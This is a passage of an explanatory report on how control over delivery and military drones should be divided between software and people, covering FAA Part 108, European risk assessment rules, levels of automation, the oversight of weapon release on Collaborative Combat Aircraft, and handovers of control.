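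More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments the FAA counted discussed right of way, and the agency asked for further comments on it in January 2026. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants drones to be able to avoid all aircraft, including those that don't broadcast their position. Many other commenters wanted crewed aircraft to broadcast, and some thought requiring this at low altitude was the only workable solution. The FAA had considered such a requirement below 500 feet but left it out because of the cost.

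Cheap portable transmitters look like the best compromise, since neither a crop sprayer nor a small drone can reliably detect the other. But police may not want to reveal where they are, and DroneXL says that most law enforcement aircraft do not broadcast their position. A transmitter can also fail without the pilot noticing, as probably happened with the identification equipment on the Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003. The FAA has asked whether the devices should warn the pilot when they stop working. Part 108 is a strong reason to require this, because a pilot whose transmitter has failed could lose the right of way without knowing it.

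### Where the rule stands

Part 108 is still a proposal. The White House office that reviews federal regulations has had the final version since 10 July 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to issue a final rule, which made it due on 7 December. The FAA missed that deadline, and the rule was still under review the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final version may differ from the proposal on any of these points, particularly right of way.

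### How Europe defines an autonomous flight

The European Union already has a general rule, Regulation 2019/947, which has applied since the end of 2020 and sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. The "open" category needs no authorisation and covers drones under 25 kg that stay within sight and below 120 metres. Most flights beyond sight belong to the "specific" category, for which the operator usually needs authorisation from a national authority. The "certified" category covers the most dangerous flights, such as those with passengers, under rules much like those for crewed aviation.

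The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which a drone "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". This is close to Scharre's meaning because it depends on what a person can do, not on how sophisticated the software is. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes autonomous operations from automatic ones, in which the drone follows programmed instructions but the pilot can step in at any time.

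Under EASA's guidance, a lost link or an emergency procedure also does not make a flight autonomous, even if the pilot cannot intervene during it. A delivery drone that loses its signal and flies home is fully autonomous on the way back in Scharre's sense, but European rules do not count this as an autonomous operation. A regulator who has to approve flights in advance needs this exception, since almost any drone might lose its link. But the exception makes a flight's legal category a poor indication of how long the drone may fly with nobody in control.

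The definition also sets no minimum time that a pilot must have to count as "able" to intervene. A pilot with a working stop button but only a third of a second to press it cannot intervene in practice. If authorities accept the button as enough, an operator could avoid the autonomous label by hiring a pilot who has too little time to use it.

A drone flown under Part 108 with an attentive coordinator would probably not count as autonomous in Europe, because the coordinator could change its course even without a joystick. It would count as autonomous if it had no coordinator. EASA does not allow autonomous operations in the open category, but an operator can seek permission for them in the specific category by completing a risk assessment.

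### Europe's risk assessment

The operator must describe the flight, identify the dangers to people on the ground and in other aircraft, and propose a level of safety equivalent to that of crewed aviation. Most operators use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which a group of national aviation authorities developed. In its current version, the main steps are:

1. Score the ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Ten times as many people per square kilometre generally adds one point.
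2. Subtract points for protective measures. A measure that removes about 90% of the risk to people, such as a well-tested parachute, takes off one point.
3. Rate the air risk from a to d, according to how likely the drone is to meet a crewed aircraft.
4. Combine the two into an assurance level from I to VI, which sets how strong the operator's evidence must be on matters such as design, maintenance and training.

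A drone 1.5 metres across that flies at 26 metres a second over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre has a ground risk of 6. If the operator can show that most people will be indoors, the score falls to 5, and a parachute lowers it to 4. With an air risk of b, the drone then needs level III, or level IV without the parachute. Level III corresponds to losing control about once in 1,000 flight hours, and level IV to once in 10,000.

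Under the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, demonstrating the level III rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 hours without a loss of control, and level IV takes 30,000. Part 108 would require 150 hours of test flights without a failure that leads to an unsafe condition (DroneXL). On their own, those hours would show only that such failures happen less than once in 50 hours, which could still mean 100 failures a day across Wing's full Dallas network. The true rate would probably be much lower, and American manufacturers would also have to meet industry design standards. Still, the FAA wants to rely less on pilots and more on machines for safety, and the test flights can provide little of the evidence needed to justify that change.

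The European scores do not depend on whether a person can intervene, which the regulation covers separately. An operator in the specific category must name a pilot for each flight or, for an autonomous operation, ensure that the pilot's responsibilities and tasks are properly allocated during every phase. One of those tasks is to end the flight if continuing it would endanger people or other aircraft, so a company that wants to fly without a pilot has to specify who or what will make that decision. Part 108 could usefully require the same of any company that flies without a coordinator.

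Europe has also taken a different approach to aircraft that do not transmit their position. In U-space, the zones a country designates for heavy drone traffic, crewed aircraft not managed by air traffic control must make their position known electronically. This burdens their pilots only in places where drones are common.

### From the pilot to the company

Part 107 makes one pilot responsible for each flight, and the FAA can suspend that pilot's certificate. Part 108 would "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations". The company would have to make sure its flights were safe and its staff met the requirements.

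This puts responsibility closer to the most important decisions, because the company chooses its software, routes, weather limits and staffing. The errors behind the Orlando and Amazon accidents occurred mostly before the drones took off. Speakers at the industry meeting welcomed the change because it would relieve pilots of undue liability. But pilots would also no longer need a licence, so the FAA could not punish them by taking it away, a penalty that falls on the individual rather than on shareholders.

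A company may also rely on outside businesses for the software that keeps drones apart, and those businesses may use vendors they do not directly control (Nilsson). If a fault in a supplier's software makes two drones collide, the company, the supplier and the vendor may all have followed their procedures, and the coordinator, who had a stop button and did not press it, would be easier to blame.

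The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A control room light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators relying on this misleading display made the accident worse by cutting the flow of emergency cooling water, and early accounts emphasised their errors.

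A flight coordinator could easily end up in the same position. For example, a coordinator in the twelfth hour of a shift might be monitoring 20 drones when one hits a crane and goes silent. The coordinator takes this for an ordinary lost link and waits, and a minute later another drone hits the same crane. The company's manual says that coordinators must intervene when necessary, so an investigator who reads only the manual would conclude that the coordinator failed to do so.

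Even though FAA rules would make the company responsible, it could still fire the coordinator, and a prosecutor could still bring charges. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB also faulted Uber for failing to oversee its drivers properly or deal with their tendency to trust the automation too much.

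Elish's argument does not excuse every supervisor. The Uber driver had been looking at a phone and might have prevented the death by watching the road. It is fair to blame a supervisor if an attentive person with the same screen and workload would have recognised the danger in time to act. The operations supervisor needs a similar test. A manager who can ground the fleet or hire more coordinators can reasonably be held responsible for a bad staffing decision, but one with the title and no budget would be another crumple zone, blamed for a problem they had no power to fix.

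Applying that test requires good records. The fact sheet says that operators would record each flight's path and the names of the staff assigned to it, and report lost links, unplanned landings and damage of more than $500. It does not mention recording how many other drones the coordinator was watching, what the screen showed or when an alert appeared. The FAA could easily add these items, since the software already has the information.

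## Setting control task by task

Supervisors deserve blame only for tasks they could control, and those tasks differ widely between systems. The table compares seven systems with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a jet-powered drone the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. The times for Patriot, Harop and terminal guidance are worked examples, not measurements.

| System | Who flies | Who navigates | Who chooses the target or landing place | Who approves the irreversible act | Time to intervene | On a lost link |
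|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET swarm | Software | Software | Commander picks the building; software picks the robots | Commander, by ordering the tactic (effects simulated) | Not measured | Commander had no usable picture for six minutes |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Interceptor's software | Interceptor's software | Software | Nobody; operator can halt it | 0.3–14.7 s for judgement | Battery can fire without headquarters |
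| Harpy without a radio link | Software | Software | Software | Crew, by launching | None | No link to lose |
| Harop | Software | Software; operator can redirect | Operator | Operator | About 17 s from 2 km | Operator cannot abort |
| Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance | Pilot, then software | Pilot, then software | Pilot | Pilot, by locking on | 30 s of a 40 s attack | Attack continues |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | Software | Software | Person picked the petrol station; software apparently picked the object | Person, by launching | None | No link to lose |
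| Wing delivery drone | Software | Software | Customer and company | Software; supervisor can end the flight | Minutes for a bad route, almost none for a sudden fall | Preset flight, loiter, landing or termination |
| CCA | Software | Software, within a person's orders | Operator assigns the target | Operator | Not stated by the Air Force | Not stated by the Air Force |

In almost every row, software flies the aircraft and people control it by setting limits or assigning tasks. Armies and delivery companies both took people off the controls because software corrects for gusts faster than a person can, and because flying by hand ties one person to one aircraft. Both also make many of their most important decisions before take-off, such as where Harpy will search or how often to check for cranes. These decisions determine what the drone will encounter when nobody is watching.

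The main difference, shown in the last column, is what a drone does when it loses its supervisor. A delivery drone abandons the delivery, while a drone with terminal guidance carries on with the attack. Each choice suits the drone's owner, because a company that stops loses a meal delivery, while an army that stops loses the chance to destroy a tank. A weapon's test results also go out of date faster, because enemy soldiers place jammers and decoys where they will do the most damage, whereas the cranes that a delivery drone must avoid aren't placed to defeat its software. And a delivery supervisor only has to prevent harm, while a weapon's supervisor must allow some attacks and stop others that may look nearly the same on the screen.

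### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers have often tried to express these differences as a number. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, published a scale with ten levels. In its later and better-known wording, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers all the options.
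3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

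The person is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 the person is out of the loop for that act, though they may still be able to reverse it. The scale separates approval from veto but doesn't specify how long the "limited time" is, so a Patriot operator with a third of a second and a base defender with 148 seconds both work at level 6.

A single rating also doesn't show which part of the work the computer does. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. These are close to Boyd's four steps. A Harop and the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado would get similar ratings for deciding, because a person had to approve each attack. Their ratings for analysis would differ, because a Harop's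 operator interprets the video, while the Patriot's software had already classified the Tornado as a missile before a person approved the attack.

Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to consider first how a level of automation would affect the person's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. They were more willing to automate information gathering and analysis heavily than to automate risky decisions, provided that the automation was reliable. The Patriot shootdowns suggest more caution about analysis. If the operator has no other source of information, heavily automating the analysis takes away most of the control that the operator seems to keep when the decision is less automated.

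### The case against levels

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy pilot, finds that designers take the numbered levels too literally. In a talk in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), she described students who hear of a level five and conclude, "I'm going to design to level five". One mission may need several levels, and the right level for a task may change with the phase of flight.

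In *Framework of Level-of-Autonomy-based Concept of Operations*, Pang, Wang and Low adapted the car industry's six levels to small drones. At level 2 the operator may take their hands off the controls but must keep watching. At level 3 they may look away for a while, at level 4 they step in only by exception, and at level 5 the drone needs no operator. The levels are easy to remember, and regulators could attach rules to each one. However, the framework assumes that the operator's share of control and the software's always add up to 100%. That is wrong for a weapon that fires only if both its software and a person agree, because each has a complete veto. It is also wrong for the Amazon drones whose propellers stopped in the rain, because after that neither the software nor any person had control.

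The Defense Science Board went further than Cummings in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), urging the Pentagon to abandon levels because they draw designers' attention to the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its users work together. The board wanted designers to work out which functions each user needs, from the vehicle's operator up to the commander, and how the division of work changes during a mission. It also wanted them to state what a design gives up. For example, a plan ideal for expected conditions may be hard to change when something unexpected happens.

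Cummings proposed sorting tasks by whether they demand skills, rules, knowledge or expertise. Keeping a drone level in wind takes skill, while flying home when the link drops means following a rule. Working out that a drone that has gone silent has probably hit something, and that the next one will hit it too, takes knowledge. Judging an ambiguous target in an unfamiliar place takes expertise. Skill-based tasks are fairly easy to automate with good sensors, and each kind after that is harder, especially under uncertainty.

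This is more useful to a designer than a number, but it describes only what a machine can do and leaves out how much harm a failure would cause. The boundary has also moved since 2018, and software now handles many tasks that used to need human knowledge. Designers should therefore test where the boundary lies for each task. Cummings showed how pieces of tape could make software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and decoys still cause similar errors in Ukraine.

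In practice, it is better to describe the task than the drone, as Scharre also argued. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel (RPASP) Working Paper* recommends naming the system, task and context for any automation, though its working group also planned to write another set of levels. Levels do little harm if each applies to one named action and is given with the time available to intervene. For example, an operator can learn something definite from "Level 6 for releasing the package, with 20 seconds to cancel", but not from "a level 4 drone".

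### Criteria for allotting control

The cases suggest five criteria. The most important is how severe an error would be and whether anyone could reverse it. A drone can correct a wrong turn but can't bring back a missile it has fired. An error can also become irreversible during a flight. For example, a route over a school is easy to change only until the drone reaches the school.

The more predictable the setting, the better limits set in advance can replace a person during the flight. They can work for a light show over a closed area or an interceptor in closed airspace, but they work badly on a busy coast, where a neutral warship may arrive hours after the crew made its decision.

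The kind of supervision that is possible depends on how much time an operator has to intervene and how reliable the link is. If there is too little time to veto an act, either a human approves it beforehand or no human controls it. The same is true if an enemy can jam the link during the attack, even if the link works for the other 99% of the flight.

Finally, there should be evidence that the person improves the result. Suppose the software would make a mistake in a share p of its actions. A supervisor catches a share c of those mistakes in time, but also wrongly stops a share f of the good actions. If each mistake does harm H and each wrongly stopped action costs C, supervision does more good than harm when

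p × c × H > (1 − p) × f × C

Suppose an attack drone would choose the wrong target once in 20 attacks, and its supervisor catches half of those errors but also stops one good attack in ten. Supervision is worthwhile if hitting the wrong target is at least 3.8 times as bad as stopping a good attack, which most people would readily accept. If poor video means that the supervisor catches only one error in 20, a wrong strike must be at least 38 times as bad for supervision to be worthwhile. Clearer video may be the better remedy in that case.

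For a delivery drone, the supervisor's wages matter too. Suppose the drone would make a dangerous error once in 100,000 flights and the supervisor catches half of these errors. Suppose the supervisor also needlessly recalls one flight in 1,000, at a cost of $10 each. At 20 drones per person, wages add 42 cents a delivery. Supervision then saves money only if a dangerous error does more than about $86,000 of damage, as a serious injury would but a dented car would not. This threshold rises as the software gets safer.

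The weak point of such calculations is c, which hardly anyone has measured, even in the OFFSET trials. The formula also covers only consequences, so someone who believes that a moral agent must consider every killing will require human approval for attacks on people whatever the result.

### When the criteria conflict

In missile defence, the severity of a mistake and the shortage of time favour different levels of human control. Shooting down a friendly jet is irreversible, which favours human approval, but waiting for approval may let a missile kill everyone on a ship. The best solution is to exercise human control earlier, by closing the airspace to friendly aircraft or narrowing the software's definition of a missile.

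That remedy fails for a drone sent to hunt moving vehicles far behind the front, because nobody can know before launch who will be there when it arrives. A person should supervise the attack because the potential harm is severe and the situation is unpredictable, but the link is too unreliable to allow it. That does not make the attack safe to leave unsupervised, so the army should either narrow the mission until limits set beforehand are adequate, for example to a particular fuel depot, or use a different weapon.

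Predictability can also make human supervision less useful. In a steady, well-tested operation, supervisors have little to correct and stop paying attention, so they contribute least to the kind of operation regulators find easiest to approve. They could contribute more where surprises are common, but there they also have more to watch and less time to understand it.

Stopping is not always the safe choice. After drones collided during the Orlando light show, the pilot thought that pausing the drones would be riskier than letting them finish. Not firing at a Shahed drone may let it hit an apartment block. Designers therefore have to identify the safest default for each stage of a task.

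### Collaborative Combat Aircraft in 2026

The CCA tests all of these criteria because it is fast and armed, faces enemy jamming, and has a supervisor who is also flying a fighter. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and eventually field about 1,000, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

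The prototypes have moved quickly through testing. Fury fired its first missile in the summer, and Vengeance followed in late November (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a Fury in flight with high-level orders (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). At the start of December, two of each type flew from Nevada to Florida for their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett gave an example of what the exercise would test: "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*).

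### Flying and navigating a CCA

As with other drones, software has to fly the CCA. Slides in the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describe the drones as "battle managed" in teams rather than "flown", with commands that state what the person wants done. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that a Vengeance crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Nobody was hurt. A fighter pilot with a tablet could hardly have saved the aircraft, but checking the calculation before take-off might have. People should therefore control this task through testing and pre-flight checks, as with the update that made Amazon's drones vulnerable to rain.

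Navigation suits a human on the loop because a pilot usually has time to reject a poor route and can reverse most errors. Shield AI, a mission software supplier, says its product can reroute a CCA around no-fly zones (The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026)). When a drone flies close to a crewed fighter, a collision could kill the fighter's pilot within seconds, so the software should keep a minimum distance by itself. A person should set that distance before the flight and be able to increase it at any time.

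A CCA may also jam enemy radars. Jamming is mostly reversible and an enemy radar may appear only briefly, so software could start jamming within limits on place and frequency while a person watches. The limits matter because a jammer can also disrupt friendly radios, including the link to other CCAs.

### Releasing a CCA's weapons

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." Only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. This rule is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which would let officials approve a CCA that selects its own targets. But it is a policy for this programme, and the Air Force could change it.

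In Fury's missile test, the software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). Because the target was digital, the test showed that the order reached the missile, but not that the operator could have recognised a false track. The AIM-120 missile uses its own radar to find the target at the end of its flight, so if it flies towards a false track, it may find a real aircraft there, as the Patriot interceptor did when it hit White's F/A-18.

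General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's major weapon programmes, said the tests would show that a CCA can run the firing sequence by itself "within pilot-defined parameters". The pilot is in the loop if those parameters specify one identified target and a time limit. But if they cover any aircraft of a certain type in a certain area, the software chooses the target, and the pilot has approved only a class of targets. The Air Force's rule appears to exclude the second arrangement, but it would be clearer if it said so.

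Even approval of a single target can go out of date. Suppose a CCA and its target fly towards each other at 300 metres per second each, and the pilot approves the shot at 70 km. If the software waits until 40 km to fire, 50 seconds pass, during which the target may turn out to be an airliner. The approval should expire after a set time, or sooner if the CCA loses the track or the link. Jamming can break the link, so no one can guarantee the Air Force's claim that the operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times". A rule that a CCA must not fire without a current link would be less convenient, but the aircraft's software could enforce it even under jamming.

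The number of CCAs per pilot determines whether the pilot can exercise any judgement when approving a shot. In 2023 an Air Force official assumed two for each advanced fighter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). Trevithick's *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (2026) reports later suggestions of between three and eight. If the same two aircraft first detect each other at 100 km, the pilot has 100 seconds to approve a shot before they are 40 km apart. With four CCAs facing four targets at once, the pilot has 25 seconds for each decision, and with eight facing eight, 12.5 seconds, while also flying a fighter that may be under fire.

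Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned on 1 December that "we risk drowning people in the data" (Trevithick). He wants software to reduce a complex battle to simple, largely intuitive decisions. That would ease the workload, but a simpler display leaves more of the analysis to the software. A pilot who sees only a red symbol and a button is in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The display should at least show which sensors support the identification, whether they are independent, and any evidence against it.

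The Air Force also buys CCA software separately from the aircraft. It has a pool of six software suppliers and expects to choose a main one by summer 2027. In one test flight, control passed from Shield AI's software to Anduril's, which repeated the same tasks (Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness*). Competition should improve the software, but it may also lead to frequent changes in the part that selects and interprets targets. The check for human approval should therefore be in a separate component that the suppliers cannot alter, so that a new version of the mission software cannot remove it by mistake.

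### A delivery drone by the same criteria

A delivery drone needs less supervision in the air because its errors are usually less severe and its surroundings more predictable. Software can fly it, choose the route and release the package, provided the software checks for people below. A person should approve the limits on weather, routes and obstacle scans, since these affect every flight. If a drone loses contact, the software should close that stretch of route at once, in time to protect the next drone. A person should decide when to reopen it, since there is then time to phone someone near the site and ask about obstacles such as a crane.

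The same division of control works for other activities that can be stopped safely. The software or the supervisor can stop the activity, but only a person can restart it. Too many false alarms would make this expensive and lead supervisors to press "restart" without looking, so the company would need to track how often stops were justified.

### Control that changes hands during a flight

A shift in control can be planned, as when a Ukrainian pilot locks on to a tank, or caused by a failed link. Control of a CCA may shift several times. In the Air Force's slides, maintenance crews launch the aircraft, controllers with different roles direct it, and either air traffic control or monitored software handles the airspace around the base. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want to pass control of their drones to one another (Trevithick).

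The danger in a handover is that each person thinks the other is in charge. Pilots who share a cockpit reduce this risk by saying aloud who has control and waiting for the other to confirm. A drone's control system could follow the same rule and leave the first controller in charge until the second accepts. It should also show the new controller every order still in force, including any approval to fire. The safest option would be to cancel those approvals at each handover, because the new controller may know something that the first did not.

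Handing a task back from software to a person is harder than handing it to the software. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains that automation takes over the routine work that keeps people in practice and leaves them the rare cases that need the most skill. A supervisor with 20 delivery drones on ten-minute flights oversees 120 flights an hour. If one flight in 10,000 needs help, the supervisor gets a request about every 83 hours, or once in two working weeks. As the software improves, requests become rarer and the supervisor becomes less prepared to handle them.

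In the ten seconds a supervisor might need to understand the situation, a delivery drone covers about 260 metres and a CCA at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 km. More time helps only if the person uses it to work out what is wrong. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had more than four minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, but they did not recognise that it had stalled.

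Cummings described one company's plan to let a robot do the dull work and bring in a person when uncertainty is highest. This makes good use of human judgement, but a person who has not been following events is least able to help at that moment. She reported a limited experiment in which supervisory control helped in normal conditions but could slow people down in a simulated accident, though they did no worse than with manual control. This result mildly supports leaving the flying to software even in an emergency.

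A handover works better when the supervisor has to make a decision rather than fly the drone. The drone should first do something safe that gives the supervisor time, such as climbing to a clear height and circling. It can then show the supervisor what has failed, what it will do next and how long they have to choose something else. If nobody responds, it should carry out the safe option, which for an attack drone means holding fire. An interceptor facing a Shahed has no equally safe option, so its commander has to decide before the alert, while there is still time to think, whether it should fire or hold if the supervisor doesn't respond.

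Supervisors also need to practice handling rare cases. A company could insert simulated failures into ordinary shifts, keeping them clearly separate from the controls of real aircraft, and record how often people respond correctly and how long they take. If most supervisors need 15 seconds but have only 10 before the drone must act, more training may make them fast enough. If it doesn't, the company should stop counting the handover as a safeguard.
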